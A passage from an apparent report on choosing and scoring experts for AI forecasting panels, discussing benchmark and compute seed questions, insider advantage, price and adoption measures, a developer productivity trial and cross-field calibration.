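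This was an unusually clean test of expertise without access to results, and the researchers showed little edge. That fits the idea that an insider's edge on benchmark questions comes mostly from having seen results. The evidence is limited, though, because 45 pairs leave a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the researchers could have had modest skill. The task also differs from a benchmark seed. Whether one idea beats another depends on details that no summary captures, while the record score on a benchmark is the best of many attempts across the industry. Some of those attempts will work, and it doesn't much matter which, so the record may well be easier to predict. Practitioners could be better at predicting it than they were at comparing ideas.

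Wen and colleagues also trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It chose correctly in 64.4 percent of the pairs that the researchers had seen and in 77 percent of a larger set of 1,585. Before training, it had done no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result with much smaller models, which outperformed leading general-purpose ones after training on a collection of 11,488 pairs. None of these models had inside access. The public record apparently contains a good deal of information about which ideas work, and models apparently learn more of it from thousands of examples with known outcomes than researchers do over a career. A diligent outsider who has made and checked many benchmark forecasts could plausibly match an insider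 on any seed question whose answer the insider hasn't seen.

### Bets on model releases

Prediction markets, where people bet money on future events, offer some hints about how much early access is worth in practice. In December 2025, several accounts on Polymarket, one of the largest, bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. Nobody has shown that the account holders worked at OpenAI. *ForesightFlow* (2026), a proposal for detecting informed trading, also includes several OpenAI product launches among its examples.

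OpenAI has since dismissed an employee over such bets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a Wired report that the employee had used confidential company information on Polymarket and similar sites. OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or the trades, so it is unclear whether any of the bets concerned a model release. In the one criminal case at an AI company, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, announced charges in May 2026 against a software engineer who allegedly made about $1.2 million on Polymarket with Google's internal data (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The bets that Fortune (2026) describes were on which people would top Google's search rankings, not on AI models. The engineer's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused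 of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

The public evidence that laboratory staff have traded on model releases is limited to suspicion and the dismissal of one employee, with no details made public. It concerns release dates rather than benchmark scores. Still, it makes it plausible that people inside these companies know answers that outsiders would pay for.

Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that prediction markets have courted people with inside information, on the grounds that their bets carry a useful signal. This is reasonable for a market, because an insider's bet moves the price towards the truth. But a panel's organisers gain nothing from inside information about the seed questions, since they will soon have the answers anyway.

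### Writing benchmark seeds with insiders on the panel

Organisers can remove a good part of the insiders' advantage by sharing what insiders know. A benchmark seed can specify who runs the test, which version they use and how many attempts the model gets. The background notes can list recent scores, the estimated ceiling and the share of faulty items. The AI 2025 organisers did much of this, but some forecasters still predicted RE-Bench scores above the ceiling, which shows that not everyone reads the notes. A forecaster who ignores them arguably deserves a lower score.

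Unpublished scores are harder to deal with. Organisers could ask panel members whether they have seen a result, but an employee may be unable to answer honestly without revealing that the result exists. Excusing laboratory staff from questions about their own employer's models only partly works. Any of several companies could have the best score on a popular benchmark, so organisers would not know whose staff to excuse from a seed question about it unless an insider told them.

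## Compute and hardware questions and hardware analysts

Every benchmark seed rests on a score that somebody has measured, but hardware questions often have no such measurement behind them. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, knows how many it has sold, and a laboratory knows how long it trained a model, but outsiders have to estimate these figures from accounts, permits and photographs. Compute seeds are typically about the number of chips sold, the power capacity of data centres, training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) or capital spending (what companies spend on buildings and equipment). Only capital spending comes more or less directly from published accounts.

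### From power to training compute

Analysts can get from one of these quantities to another with two formulas:

chips = site power ÷ power per chip

training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. The table below applies the formulas to Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts its IT power, the most that its computing equipment can draw, at 946 megawatts. Utilisation and running time are assumptions, and the last column is a judgment about who is likely to know each figure.

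| Step | Figure | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Site power | 946 megawatts | Energy analysts, readers of permits and satellite images |
| Power per chip, with its share of other IT equipment | 2.15 kilowatts | Server engineers |
| Number of chips | 440,000 | Chip-supply analysts |
| Peak speed per chip | 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second | Chip specialists |
| Utilisation | 35% (assumed) | Engineers who train large models |
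| Running time | 90 days (assumed) | Staff of the laboratory |
| Training compute | 6 × 10²⁷ operations | |

Together the chips can perform 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second. At 35 percent utilisation, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁷ operations in ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds. That is twelve times the figure Epoch AI gives for Grok 4, which it has listed as the largest known training run.

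For this site the first division is circular. SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, lists 110,000 processors with 210 megawatts, another 110,000 with 220 megawatts, and a planned expansion of at least 220,000 with over 400 megawatts. Epoch AI took these 830 megawatts as the power of the servers and added 14 percent for other IT equipment, for a total of 946 megawatts. It then used satellite images of the cooling equipment to judge that the expansion was in place by June. Where a company discloses less, the estimate does start from power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres describes how its researchers count the fans on the cooling units, estimate how much heat these can remove, and work back from that to the power and then to the number of chips.

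A specialist also knows which figures are easy to misread. "GB200" can mean a unit that contains two of Nvidia's processors, so a reader of the S-1 could easily double the chip count. The power figures show that the 110,000 are single processors, because 210 megawatts divided among them is 1.9 kilowatts each, about right for one processor and its share of the server. Nvidia's data sheets also usually quote a speed that applies only to a special kind of calculation and is twice the normal one. Someone who doubled the chip count and used that speed would overestimate the total computing power by a factor of four.

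Most of the uncertainty in estimating a training run's compute comes after the power estimate. Epoch AI says about 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But Anthropic and the software company Cursor also use Colossus 2, so one training run may get only part of it. A run that uses a third of the site for 60 days at 25 percent utilisation would perform about 10²⁷ operations. A run that uses the whole site for 120 days at 45 percent would perform about 10²⁸. An energy analyst can do little to narrow that tenfold range, but an engineer at the laboratory might narrow it a lot. So "hardware analyst" covers several kinds of expert, and a seed about training compute may suit laboratory staff better than chip analysts.

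### How a definition can decide the score

The question "How fast is AI computing capacity growing?" has several defensible answers. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In November, its *Data Insights* reported that the total capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

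The October figure counts only new chips, while the November figure counts all chips. The November figure also allows for memory and communication between chips, not just raw speed. This second difference seems to explain most of the gap, because total capacity measured by raw speed grew only 2.6-fold over the same year. Total capacity and new installations can still grow at different rates. In 2025, by another Epoch AI estimate, the world's total AI computing power tripled while new installations grew 2.7-fold.

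Suppose an expert gives 1.8, 2.3 and 3.5 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for growth over the past year. The answer is 2.5, just above the median, under one definition of growth and 4.6, above the 95th percentile, under another. If the answers to the expert's ten seed questions fall into the four ranges set by the percentiles with counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1 under the first definition, the second changes the counts to 1, 4, 3 and 2. The accuracy score then drops from 0.83 to 0.31, even though the expert knows just as much about chips.

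Power has the same problem. Colossus 2 has 830 megawatts counting only servers, 946 counting all IT equipment, and about 1,320 counting cooling, lighting and losses as well, for which Epoch AI normally adds 40 percent. Sources dated 6 November 2026 also disagree on which AI data centre is the largest. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, first with 1,037 megawatts. A report listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page calls Colossus 2 the world's largest, presumably by computing capacity.

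A vague question may penalise the better expert. Someone who knows three definitions of a term would sensibly give a range that covers them all, and would get a lower information score than a colleague who knows only the definition the organisers happened to mean. Organisers can easily avoid this by specifying the quantity, the unit, the date and the source that will settle the answer.

### One organisation's estimates as true answers

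Naming the source in a seed question creates another difficulty, because many "true" answers about AI hardware are estimates from Epoch AI. A high score on these questions may mainly show that the expert reads Epoch AI.

A seed question might ask what Colossus 2 cost to build. Epoch AI's page gives $35.8 billion. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power for every site, whatever chips are inside. For 0.946 gigawatts, that comes to $35.9 billion. An expert who had read both pages could answer almost exactly without knowing anything about what SpaceXAI paid for its chips, land or labour.

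The opposite case, in which an expert is right but scored as wrong, is worse. If the site's real IT power were 1,150 megawatts, Epoch AI's estimate of 946 would still be well within its stated margin of error, but an engineer who worked there and gave a range of 1,100 to 1,200 would miss the seed question's answer. Estimates of chip sales are no more precise. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that most of its 90 percent intervals span a factor of about two, and that its estimates for Amazon's chips are the least certain.

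The estimates also change. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of revisions, records that on 6 November 2026 the estimate for a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in China, went from 184 megawatts to 170, and the estimate of its computing power fell by 9 percent. A revision like this could make an expert's narrow range wrong overnight, so organisers would need to say in advance which version they will use for scoring.

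This objection has limits. Epoch AI's estimates seem reasonably accurate. In the two cases where its researchers learned a site's true cooling capacity, their model had been almost exactly right, and elsewhere its results were between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value (they had tuned the model on some of the same data, which makes it look more accurate). Following the best public source is also part of a hardware analyst's job. And if the organisers plan to settle their target questions with the same database, an expert who understands its conventions has an advantage on those questions too.

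Reading Epoch AI also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. It predicted that Colossus 2 would have the computing power of 1.4 million H100s in 2026 (the H100 is an older Nvidia chip used as a common unit). Its current estimate is 1.11 million, so an expert who copied the forecast would be about a quarter too high, unless the data center expands in the last weeks of the year.

Organisers can avoid much of the problem by basing seed questions on company accounts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts from Nvidia's reported revenue, which included $102.3 billion from computing products in the year to January 2025. A question about that revenue tests much the same knowledge as a question about chips sold, and its answer doesn't depend on a model.

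### Specialised analysts and their accuracy

No published study seems to compare hardware analysts with other AI experts on the same questions. Sarma and colleagues list tracking the calibration of different types of forecaster as a priority for the field. The types they name are machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets.

The nearest large body of evidence concerns financial analysts, whose forecasts of company earnings have long public records. Michael Clement found in 1999 that analysts who followed more companies made less accurate forecasts, presumably because they had less time for each. *The Effect of Accounting Reporting Complexity on Financial Analysts* reports that complicated accounts reduce accuracy, but less so for analysts who have followed the firm for longer or who cover fewer industries. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics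 and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that bold forecasts were more accurate than those that stayed close to other analysts' forecasts, and that analysts who covered fewer industries were more likely to make bold ones.

These findings favour specialists, and the last is especially relevant to a panel, which gains little from members who repeat the consensus. But they compare analysts only with other analysts, so they don't show that a chip analyst would beat an AI researcher at forecasting chip sales. Brokerages may also give narrow portfolios to people who were already better, and the differences in accuracy tend to be small in dollar terms.

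Wall Street's recent forecasts of capital spending by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, are much closer to the subject of a compute seed, and they were poor. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that at the start of both 2024 and 2025 the analysts' consensus implied growth of about 20 percent for the year, and that actual growth exceeded 50 percent both times. In December 2025, the consensus for 2026 was $527 billion.

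The table below compares the consensus with a forecast that requires no expertise, that spending will grow at the same rate as the year before. The outcomes and the earlier totals come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The consensus figures for 2024 and 2025 are approximate because they apply Goldman Sachs' 20 percent to Vanguard's totals, and the two firms may not count the same companies.

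| Year | Analysts' consensus | Previous year's growth repeated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $185 billion | $149 billion | $241 billion |
| 2025 | $289 billion | $377 billion | $416 billion |
| 2026 | $527 billion | $718 billion | $777 billion |

Vanguard labels the 2026 figure as actual spending, but the year is unfinished, so it must be partly an estimate. The consensus was too low by 23 percent in 2024, 30 percent in 2025 and 32 percent in 2026. The simple rule did worse than the consensus in 2024, because spending had dipped slightly in 2023, but it missed by only 9 percent in 2025 and 8 percent in 2026. An outsider using the rule would have beaten the specialists' consensus in two of the three years.

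Some individual analysts were surely closer than the consensus, which is an average. Goldman Sachs strategists warned in December 2025 that the estimates had been too low two years running. Based on earlier investment booms, they suggested that 2026 spending could be as much as $200 billion above the consensus. That would have been $727 billion, within 7 percent of the outcome. Knowing how one's profession tends to err is valuable expertise, and seed questions with known answers can detect it.

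The consensus forecast for 2026 capital spending improved quickly once the companies announced their plans. It had been $465 billion before the third-quarter results of 2025. By 9 February 2026, Alphabet had said it would spend $175 to $185 billion, Amazon $200 billion and Meta $115 to $135 billion, all far more than analysts had expected. Chalfin and Pugh (2026) raised their estimate for the five largest companies to about $750 billion in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026*. A seed about 2026 spending would therefore have tested foresight in December, but by late February it would mostly have tested attention to the news.

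The three misses were also all in the same direction. An analyst who gave growth above 40 percent only a 5 percent chance each year would have had three true answers above their 95th percentile. On ten seeds, three such misses can bring the accuracy score down to about 0.05, as in the o3 example. But the misses are strongly correlated, because they all reflect one surprise, the scale of the AI building boom.

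Broader forecasting studies show no sign of a large advantage for experts either. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. According to its report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers. Individuals in neither group beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. However, the questions ranged from AI benchmarks to carbon capture, and hardware analysts were not a separate group.

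The institute did ask about hardware in a late 2025 survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. They forecast how much capacity the world's hyperscale data centres, those of at least 100 megawatts, would have by the end of 2030. The 2024 figure was 36 gigawatts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives medians of 92 gigawatts for the experts and 86 for the superforecasters, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Both are near the middle of the International Energy Agency's projection of 62 to 108 gigawatts, so the two groups may have relied on the same source. The survey also asked about capacity at the end of 2026 and 2027, and those answers could provide the missing comparison fairly soon if the institute scores the panel's hardware specialists separately from its other experts.

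## Price and adoption questions, economists and industry watchers

Forecasting AI prices and forecasting AI adoption take different kinds of knowledge, though both concern AI as a product that people buy. Price seeds favour people who follow price lists and model releases, while adoption seeds favour people who know how surveys define a firm, a worker and "use". An economist or an industry watcher, such as a technology analyst or a trade journalist, may have either kind of knowledge, both or neither.

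### The price of a benchmark answer

Epoch AI tracks the "price of thought", the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put the average fall at 13-fold a year. In their example, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

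Suppose organisers had asked a panel in January 2025 what that score would cost 18 months later. An expert who applied the average rate would have calculated

30 cents ÷ 13^1.5 = 30 ÷ 46.9 = 0.64 cents,

which is about 16 times too high. Even a range from 0.1 to 4 cents around that median would have missed the answer.

The definitions explain part of the gap. The 13-fold figure is an average over five benchmarks and over scores that models first reached at different times. When a score is new, the price of reaching it falls by 66 percent a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, the decline slows to 32 percent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up.

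If 75 percent on GPQA Diamond was still a fairly new achievement in January 2025, the average was the wrong rate to use. A price that fell at the faster rate at first, then slowed steadily towards the slower rate, would drop about 136-fold in 18 months, to 0.22 cents. That estimate is much closer, but still about five times too high.

The rest probably has several causes. Rates differ by benchmark, from 7-fold a year on some games to 19-fold on some mathematics tests. The example ends just after the release of a cheap new model lowered the price, and Roodman and Bye may have picked it because it is striking.

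An expert who knew how AI companies sell their models could have closed more of the gap. The companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, so the cost of a question depends on the price per token and the number of tokens the model uses to answer. Someone who had watched small, cheap models catch up with the previous year's best ones would have expected the cost to fall steeply, or at least given a range that reached far below half a cent. General knowledge of economics would have helped much less.

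### Several answers to one price question

The price of thought is only one measure of AI prices. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures listed prices for text and code models from January 2025 to July 2026, almost exactly the period of the GPQA example. The table compares Zhu's results, in the first three rows, with those of Roodman and Bye.

| What is measured | Change per year | Change over 18 months |
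|---|---|---|
| Average listed price of the models on sale | up 7% | up 11% |
| Listed price of the same models from month to month | down 7% | down 10% |
| Listed price adjusted for capability | down 40% | down 53% |
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score, at the average rate since 2023 | down 92% | down 98% |
| Cheapest way to reach 75% on GPQA Diamond | down 99% | down 99.9% |

So an expert could say that AI prices rose slightly or that they fell by 99.9 percent, and be right under some definition. Other estimates of the price of a fixed level of performance also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one source that puts the fall in token prices at 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

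The second and third rows differ because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model by much, and instead release a better one at a similar price. An index that follows each model separately doesn't account for this improvement, whereas Zhu's adjusted index estimates how the price of a given amount of capability changes. The adjusted price falls in steps when new models arrive. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

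The answer to a seed about next quarter's prices depends largely on whether a cheap new model comes out by then. People who follow releases closely will have some idea, but the companies' own staff may already know. Evaluation insiders have the same advantage on benchmark seeds.

Zhu's adjusted index would make a poor seed answer in any case, because its 95 percent interval runs from an annual fall of about 10 percent to one of 59 percent, and its central estimate depends on how one handles errors in the capability scores. The listed price of a named model is easy to check, but it changes so little that "the same as today" is usually a good forecast. Organisers could instead ask what the lowest listed price will be on a set date among models that score above 75 percent on a named benchmark.

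They would still have to define the price. Providers charge different amounts for the text a customer sends and the text the model writes, and Zhu combines the two in a ratio of three to one. Zhu also found a model with three kinds of price on its release day: the developer's discounted launch price, the regular price a price-tracking site recorded, and resellers' prices.

Data on the cost of a completed task are limited, though it might seem a more useful quantity. Zhu could not establish that this cost, adjusted for quality, had fallen. That doesn't contradict Epoch AI's estimate, because Zhu had token counts from only one point in mid-2026 and applied them to every earlier month.

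### What counts as using AI

Adoption figures vary largely for reasons unrelated to listed prices. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. The Real-Time Population Survey, which economists use to track generative AI use among individuals, found in November 2025 that 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares these two surveys with a third, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of business executives.

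| What the figure counts | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in any business function | Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | Business Trends and Outlook Survey | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | Real-Time Population Survey | 41% |
| Workers who used it daily in the previous week | Real-Time Population Survey | 12% |
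| Firms that use AI, weighted by number of employees | Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Fed) | 78% |
| Firms that use large language models, weighted by number of employees | Survey of Business Uncertainty | 54% |

All six figures date from around the end of 2025. The second comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, and the other five come from Allen.

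The first two rows come from the same survey and differ only in weighting. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of the workers. Suppose that 43 percent of these large firms use AI and 18 percent of smaller ones do. The share of all firms is then 0.991 × 18 + 0.009 × 43, or about 18 percent, because the large firms hardly count. Weighted by employees, the share is 0.44 × 18 + 0.56 × 43, or about 32 percent. (The 43 and 18 are illustrative, chosen to match the published totals.)

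Allen thinks the surveys disagree mainly because they sample and count different things, and attributes a considerable share of the gap between the two business surveys to firm size. But weighting the Census figure by employees closes only 14 of the 60 points between 18 and 78 percent. Most of the remaining gap must come from something else, perhaps the wording of the questions or who answers them. Allen notes that respondents to the Census survey may think only of substantial use, and that senior executives may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

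The Census figure for the share of firms using AI, weighted by employees, is 32 percent, which is lower than the 41 percent of workers who say they use generative AI. The weighted share should normally be higher because it counts everyone at a firm that uses AI, so an expert who knew only the weighting rule would have got the order wrong.

A change in the Census question shows how much survey wording can affect a seed score. Until late 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". Allen reports that the share had grown by 3.9 percentage points, or 68 percent, in the year to September, which implies about 9.6 percent of businesses. A forecaster who extended that trend to the end of the year would have predicted about 11 percent. But in November the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the year-end figure was 18 percent.

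Following every model release of 2025 would not have helped anyone predict that figure. Someone who knew about the new question wording would have expected a jump, but its size was still hard to predict, because the change raised the reported share by 47 percent in professional services and by 159 percent in manufacturing.

Survey specialists also know where to find a ready-made forecast. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they expect to be using AI in six months. About 9 percent said yes at the start of 2025, and the actual share was in line with that by the end of June. At the end of 2025 the expected share was over 20 percent, which may have been a little high, since actual use had not risen above 20 percent by early May. Even so, that forecast would have been a good starting point for a panel member who knew about the question.

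### Whether to split the category

The two worked examples support splitting the category, because the knowledge that was useful for each question would not have helped with the other. For the price question, it helped to know how fast a new level of performance gets cheaper and how companies price small models, while for the adoption question it helped to know the wording of a government questionnaire.

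But there are reasons to keep the category together. Both examples rewarded people who check what a number means, a habit that could help with any seed question, including one about chips. Some questions also belong to both halves. AI companies' revenue, which the AI 2025 respondents badly underestimated, depends on both the number of customers and what they pay. No published study seems to have scored the same people on both price and adoption questions, so nobody knows how closely the two skills are related.

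Organisers should probably treat price and adoption as separate when they write the questions. If every seed in the category is about prices and the targets are about how many firms will use AI in 2030, the scores will measure how well experts judge prices, not adoption. Labelling each seed as price or adoption takes little effort, and it would let researchers check later whether experts' scores on the two agree.

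### A trial that economists and machine-learning experts both misjudged

Economists might be expected to do better than machine-learning experts on questions about what AI does for the people who use it. These questions go beyond adoption, because a firm can use AI without getting any faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) provides a rare direct comparison of the two professions.

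In their trial, 16 experienced software developers completed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each on average. The developers worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve, and had contributed to them for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of early 2025. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed.

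Becker and colleagues asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result of the trial. The forecasters read a detailed description of the trial and the projects, and could earn $50, or sometimes $100, for an accurate answer.

| | Economists | Machine-learning experts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasters | 34 | 54 |
| Average forecast | 39% less time | 38% less time |
| Median forecast | 37.5% less | 33% less |
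| Middle half of the forecasts | 26% to 56% less | 20% to 56% less |
| Forecast least favourable to AI | 82% more | no change |

The economists' and machine-learning experts' average forecasts differ by about one percentage point, and both are almost 60 points from the result. No machine-learning expert predicted that AI would slow the developers down. At least one economist did, but that forecast, of 82 percent more time, was further from the result than a forecast of no change would have been.

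The economists arguably had a useful clue from earlier studies of generative AI at work, several of them by economists. Those studies tended to find that it helped less experienced workers most, and these developers were highly experienced. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' familiarity with their projects contributed to the slowdown. If the economists considered the earlier findings, doing so didn't improve their average forecast.

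The developers came closer but still got the direction of the effect wrong. They predicted that AI would save them 24 percent of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved 20 percent. They judged reasonably well which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, but their knowledge of the work was evidently not enough to predict how AI would affect it.

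Like each row of the AI 2025 survey, the trial provides only one outcome, however many people forecast it. The forecasters also gave only a best guess, so the trial can't be used to judge whether either profession knew how uncertain to be. An economist whose best guess was 39 percent less time, but who saw a real chance of a slowdown, might have given a good range. Using the trial as a seed would have lowered nearly everyone's score without helping the organisers decide which profession to trust.

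### When the answer itself is unreliable

The results of the follow-up to the trial are hard to use as a source of new seeds. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but announced in February 2026 that the data gave an unreliable signal of AI's effect.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The experiment therefore tended to miss the people and tasks for which AI saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more developers. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long any one task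 had taken.

The raw results suggest that AI saved developers a modest amount of time. Ten developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, and that developers were likely benefiting more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

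An expert who had predicted a 35 percent saving in the second experiment would have looked overoptimistic against either figure, yet might have been right about developers in general. Organisers could have used the published estimate as the true answer if their question had asked specifically for that estimate. But they would then have been testing, in part, whether experts could foresee who would drop out. A survey methodologist might do well at that without knowing much about AI or productivity.

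### Where economists, AI experts and superforecasters disagree

The two professions also look alike in a much broader survey. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from AI companies and policy research organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

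Respondents forecast the American economy twice, first as they expected it to develop and then assuming rapid AI progress, in which AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table shows each group's median forecast. Growth figures are annual averages over five years, and labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
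|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth to 2030 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| GDP growth to 2050 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| GDP growth to 2050 with rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Labour force participation in 2050 | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% |
| Labour force participation in 2050 with rapid AI progress | 55% | 54% | 54.6% |

The largest gap in growth forecasts was between the economists' 3.5 percent and the AI experts' 5.3 percent, which is small compared with the uncertainty within either group. The economists' median 10th and 90th percentiles for the same question were 1 and 7 percent. Karger and colleagues conclude more generally that differences between groups are small compared with disagreement within them.

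They also examined what the experts disagreed about. Two people can give different growth forecasts because one expects faster AI progress, or because they expect the same progress to have different effects. For long-run outcomes, the second kind of disagreement mattered more. A panel with target questions about growth or employment would therefore learn little from seed questions about benchmarks about the issue that most divides its members. Seed questions about adoption or measured effects on work are closer to that issue, even if good ones are harder to write.

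These findings show how much the groups disagree, but not how accurate they are. Nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2030 or 2050, and groups that agree may all be wrong, as the economists and machine-learning experts were about the software trial. The samples also may not represent their professions. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 121, and they reweighted the economists by experience and region but not the smaller groups.

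The spread of forecasts within each group is still a good reason not to weight people by job title. The middle half of the AI experts put the probability of slow AI progress by 2030 at between about 17 and 60 percent. An organiser who gave every AI expert more weight would add weight to both ends of that range.

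## Whether skill in one category carries over to another

Job titles are a poor guide to who forecasts AI well, so organisers have to rely on seed scores, which cover only the subjects of the seed questions. Suppose a hardware analyst does best on ten compute seeds and so gets most of the weight when the panel estimates what a benchmark answer will cost in 2030. That weighting makes sense if the analyst's skill on compute questions carries over to questions about benchmark costs.

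Skill on calibration questions could be a general skill at judging uncertainty. People with this skill know roughly how wrong their estimates tend to be and widen their ranges to match, whatever the subject. Questions in any category would then reveal it, so the same experts would score best in every category. Weighting experts by their answers to calibration questions about compute would improve price forecasts about as much as weighting them by their answers to questions about prices.

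The rival hypothesis is that skill is specific to a field. The analyst knows from experience how far chip shipments can stray from plan, but lacks that experience with subscription prices. If so, the ranking of experts would change from one category to the next, and weights based on seed questions about compute would do no better on price questions than random weights. They could make the panel's price forecasts considerably worse if the analyst gave equally narrow ranges in both categories.

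Each hypothesis could be right about part of the performance weight. Giving wide enough ranges protects the accuracy score and may well be a general habit, while knowledge of the subject should matter more for the information score.

### Weights from irrelevant seeds

The most direct test comes from outside AI. In *What is a Good Calibration Question?*, Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2021) compared the classical model against equal weighting when the seeds included many "irrelevant" questions, ones most people would place outside the field of the target questions. They calculated weights from relevant seeds and from irrelevant ones, then tested the combinations on questions not used to set the weights.

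The two kinds of seed produced weights that performed about equally well. This is only weak evidence for a general skill, because the weights did not help much. Performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score, which is accuracy times information, but not on accuracy alone, so the gain must have come from narrower distributions.

Narrower distributions don't require any skill at picking experts. Suppose one expert gives a 90 percent range of 40 to 60 for a quantity between 0 and 100, and another gives 60 to 80. The equal-weight average of their distributions has a 90 percent range of about 40 to 80, twice as wide as either expert's, because it covers both opinions. Choosing one of the two experts by coin toss would halve the width. Weights from irrelevant seeds could raise the information score in the same way, by concentrating on a few people. This is only a possible explanation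 of the result, but it would account for the lack of a gain in accuracy.

Hemming and colleagues also found that experts could not adapt their knowledge across vastly different fields, which favours the field-tied hypothesis. With irrelevant seed questions, in-sample validation did not accurately predict how the combinations would do out of sample. In-sample validation means scoring the weighted combination on the same seeds that set the weights. The Great Lakes study's score of 0.93 came from this kind of validation.

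They advise using equal weights when relevant seeds are lacking, probably in large part because of the validation problem. Organisers who scored an AI panel on rainfall and football would get a set of weights and perhaps a misleadingly high validation score, but they would have no good way to tell whether the weights had helped. They would also have used up some of the experts' patience. Equal weights need no seed questions and did as well on accuracy.

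Hemming and colleagues recommend improving the judgments by other means instead, and Hanea and colleagues describe several. Organisers can recruit people with varied backgrounds, since the average of a diverse group tends to beat a single expert with excellent credentials. They can also let experts answer privately, discuss their reasons, and then revise their answers in private. Five to twelve experts are enough for a fairly stable simple average.

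An AI panel falls between the study's two cases. Compute, prices and benchmarks are much more closely related than "vastly different" fields, so some knowledge should carry over. For example, a hardware analyst knows roughly what it costs to run a chip for an hour, and that cost limits how cheaply a company can sell answers without losing money. Nobody has measured how much such knowledge helps with seed questions about prices.

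### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, included AI questions among many others, so it can be used to compare specialists with generalists. The institute wanted to find out whether people with opposing views on threats to humanity could change one another's minds, and whether people who are more accurate in the short run tend to hold particular views about the long run. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have known answers, and these cover bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

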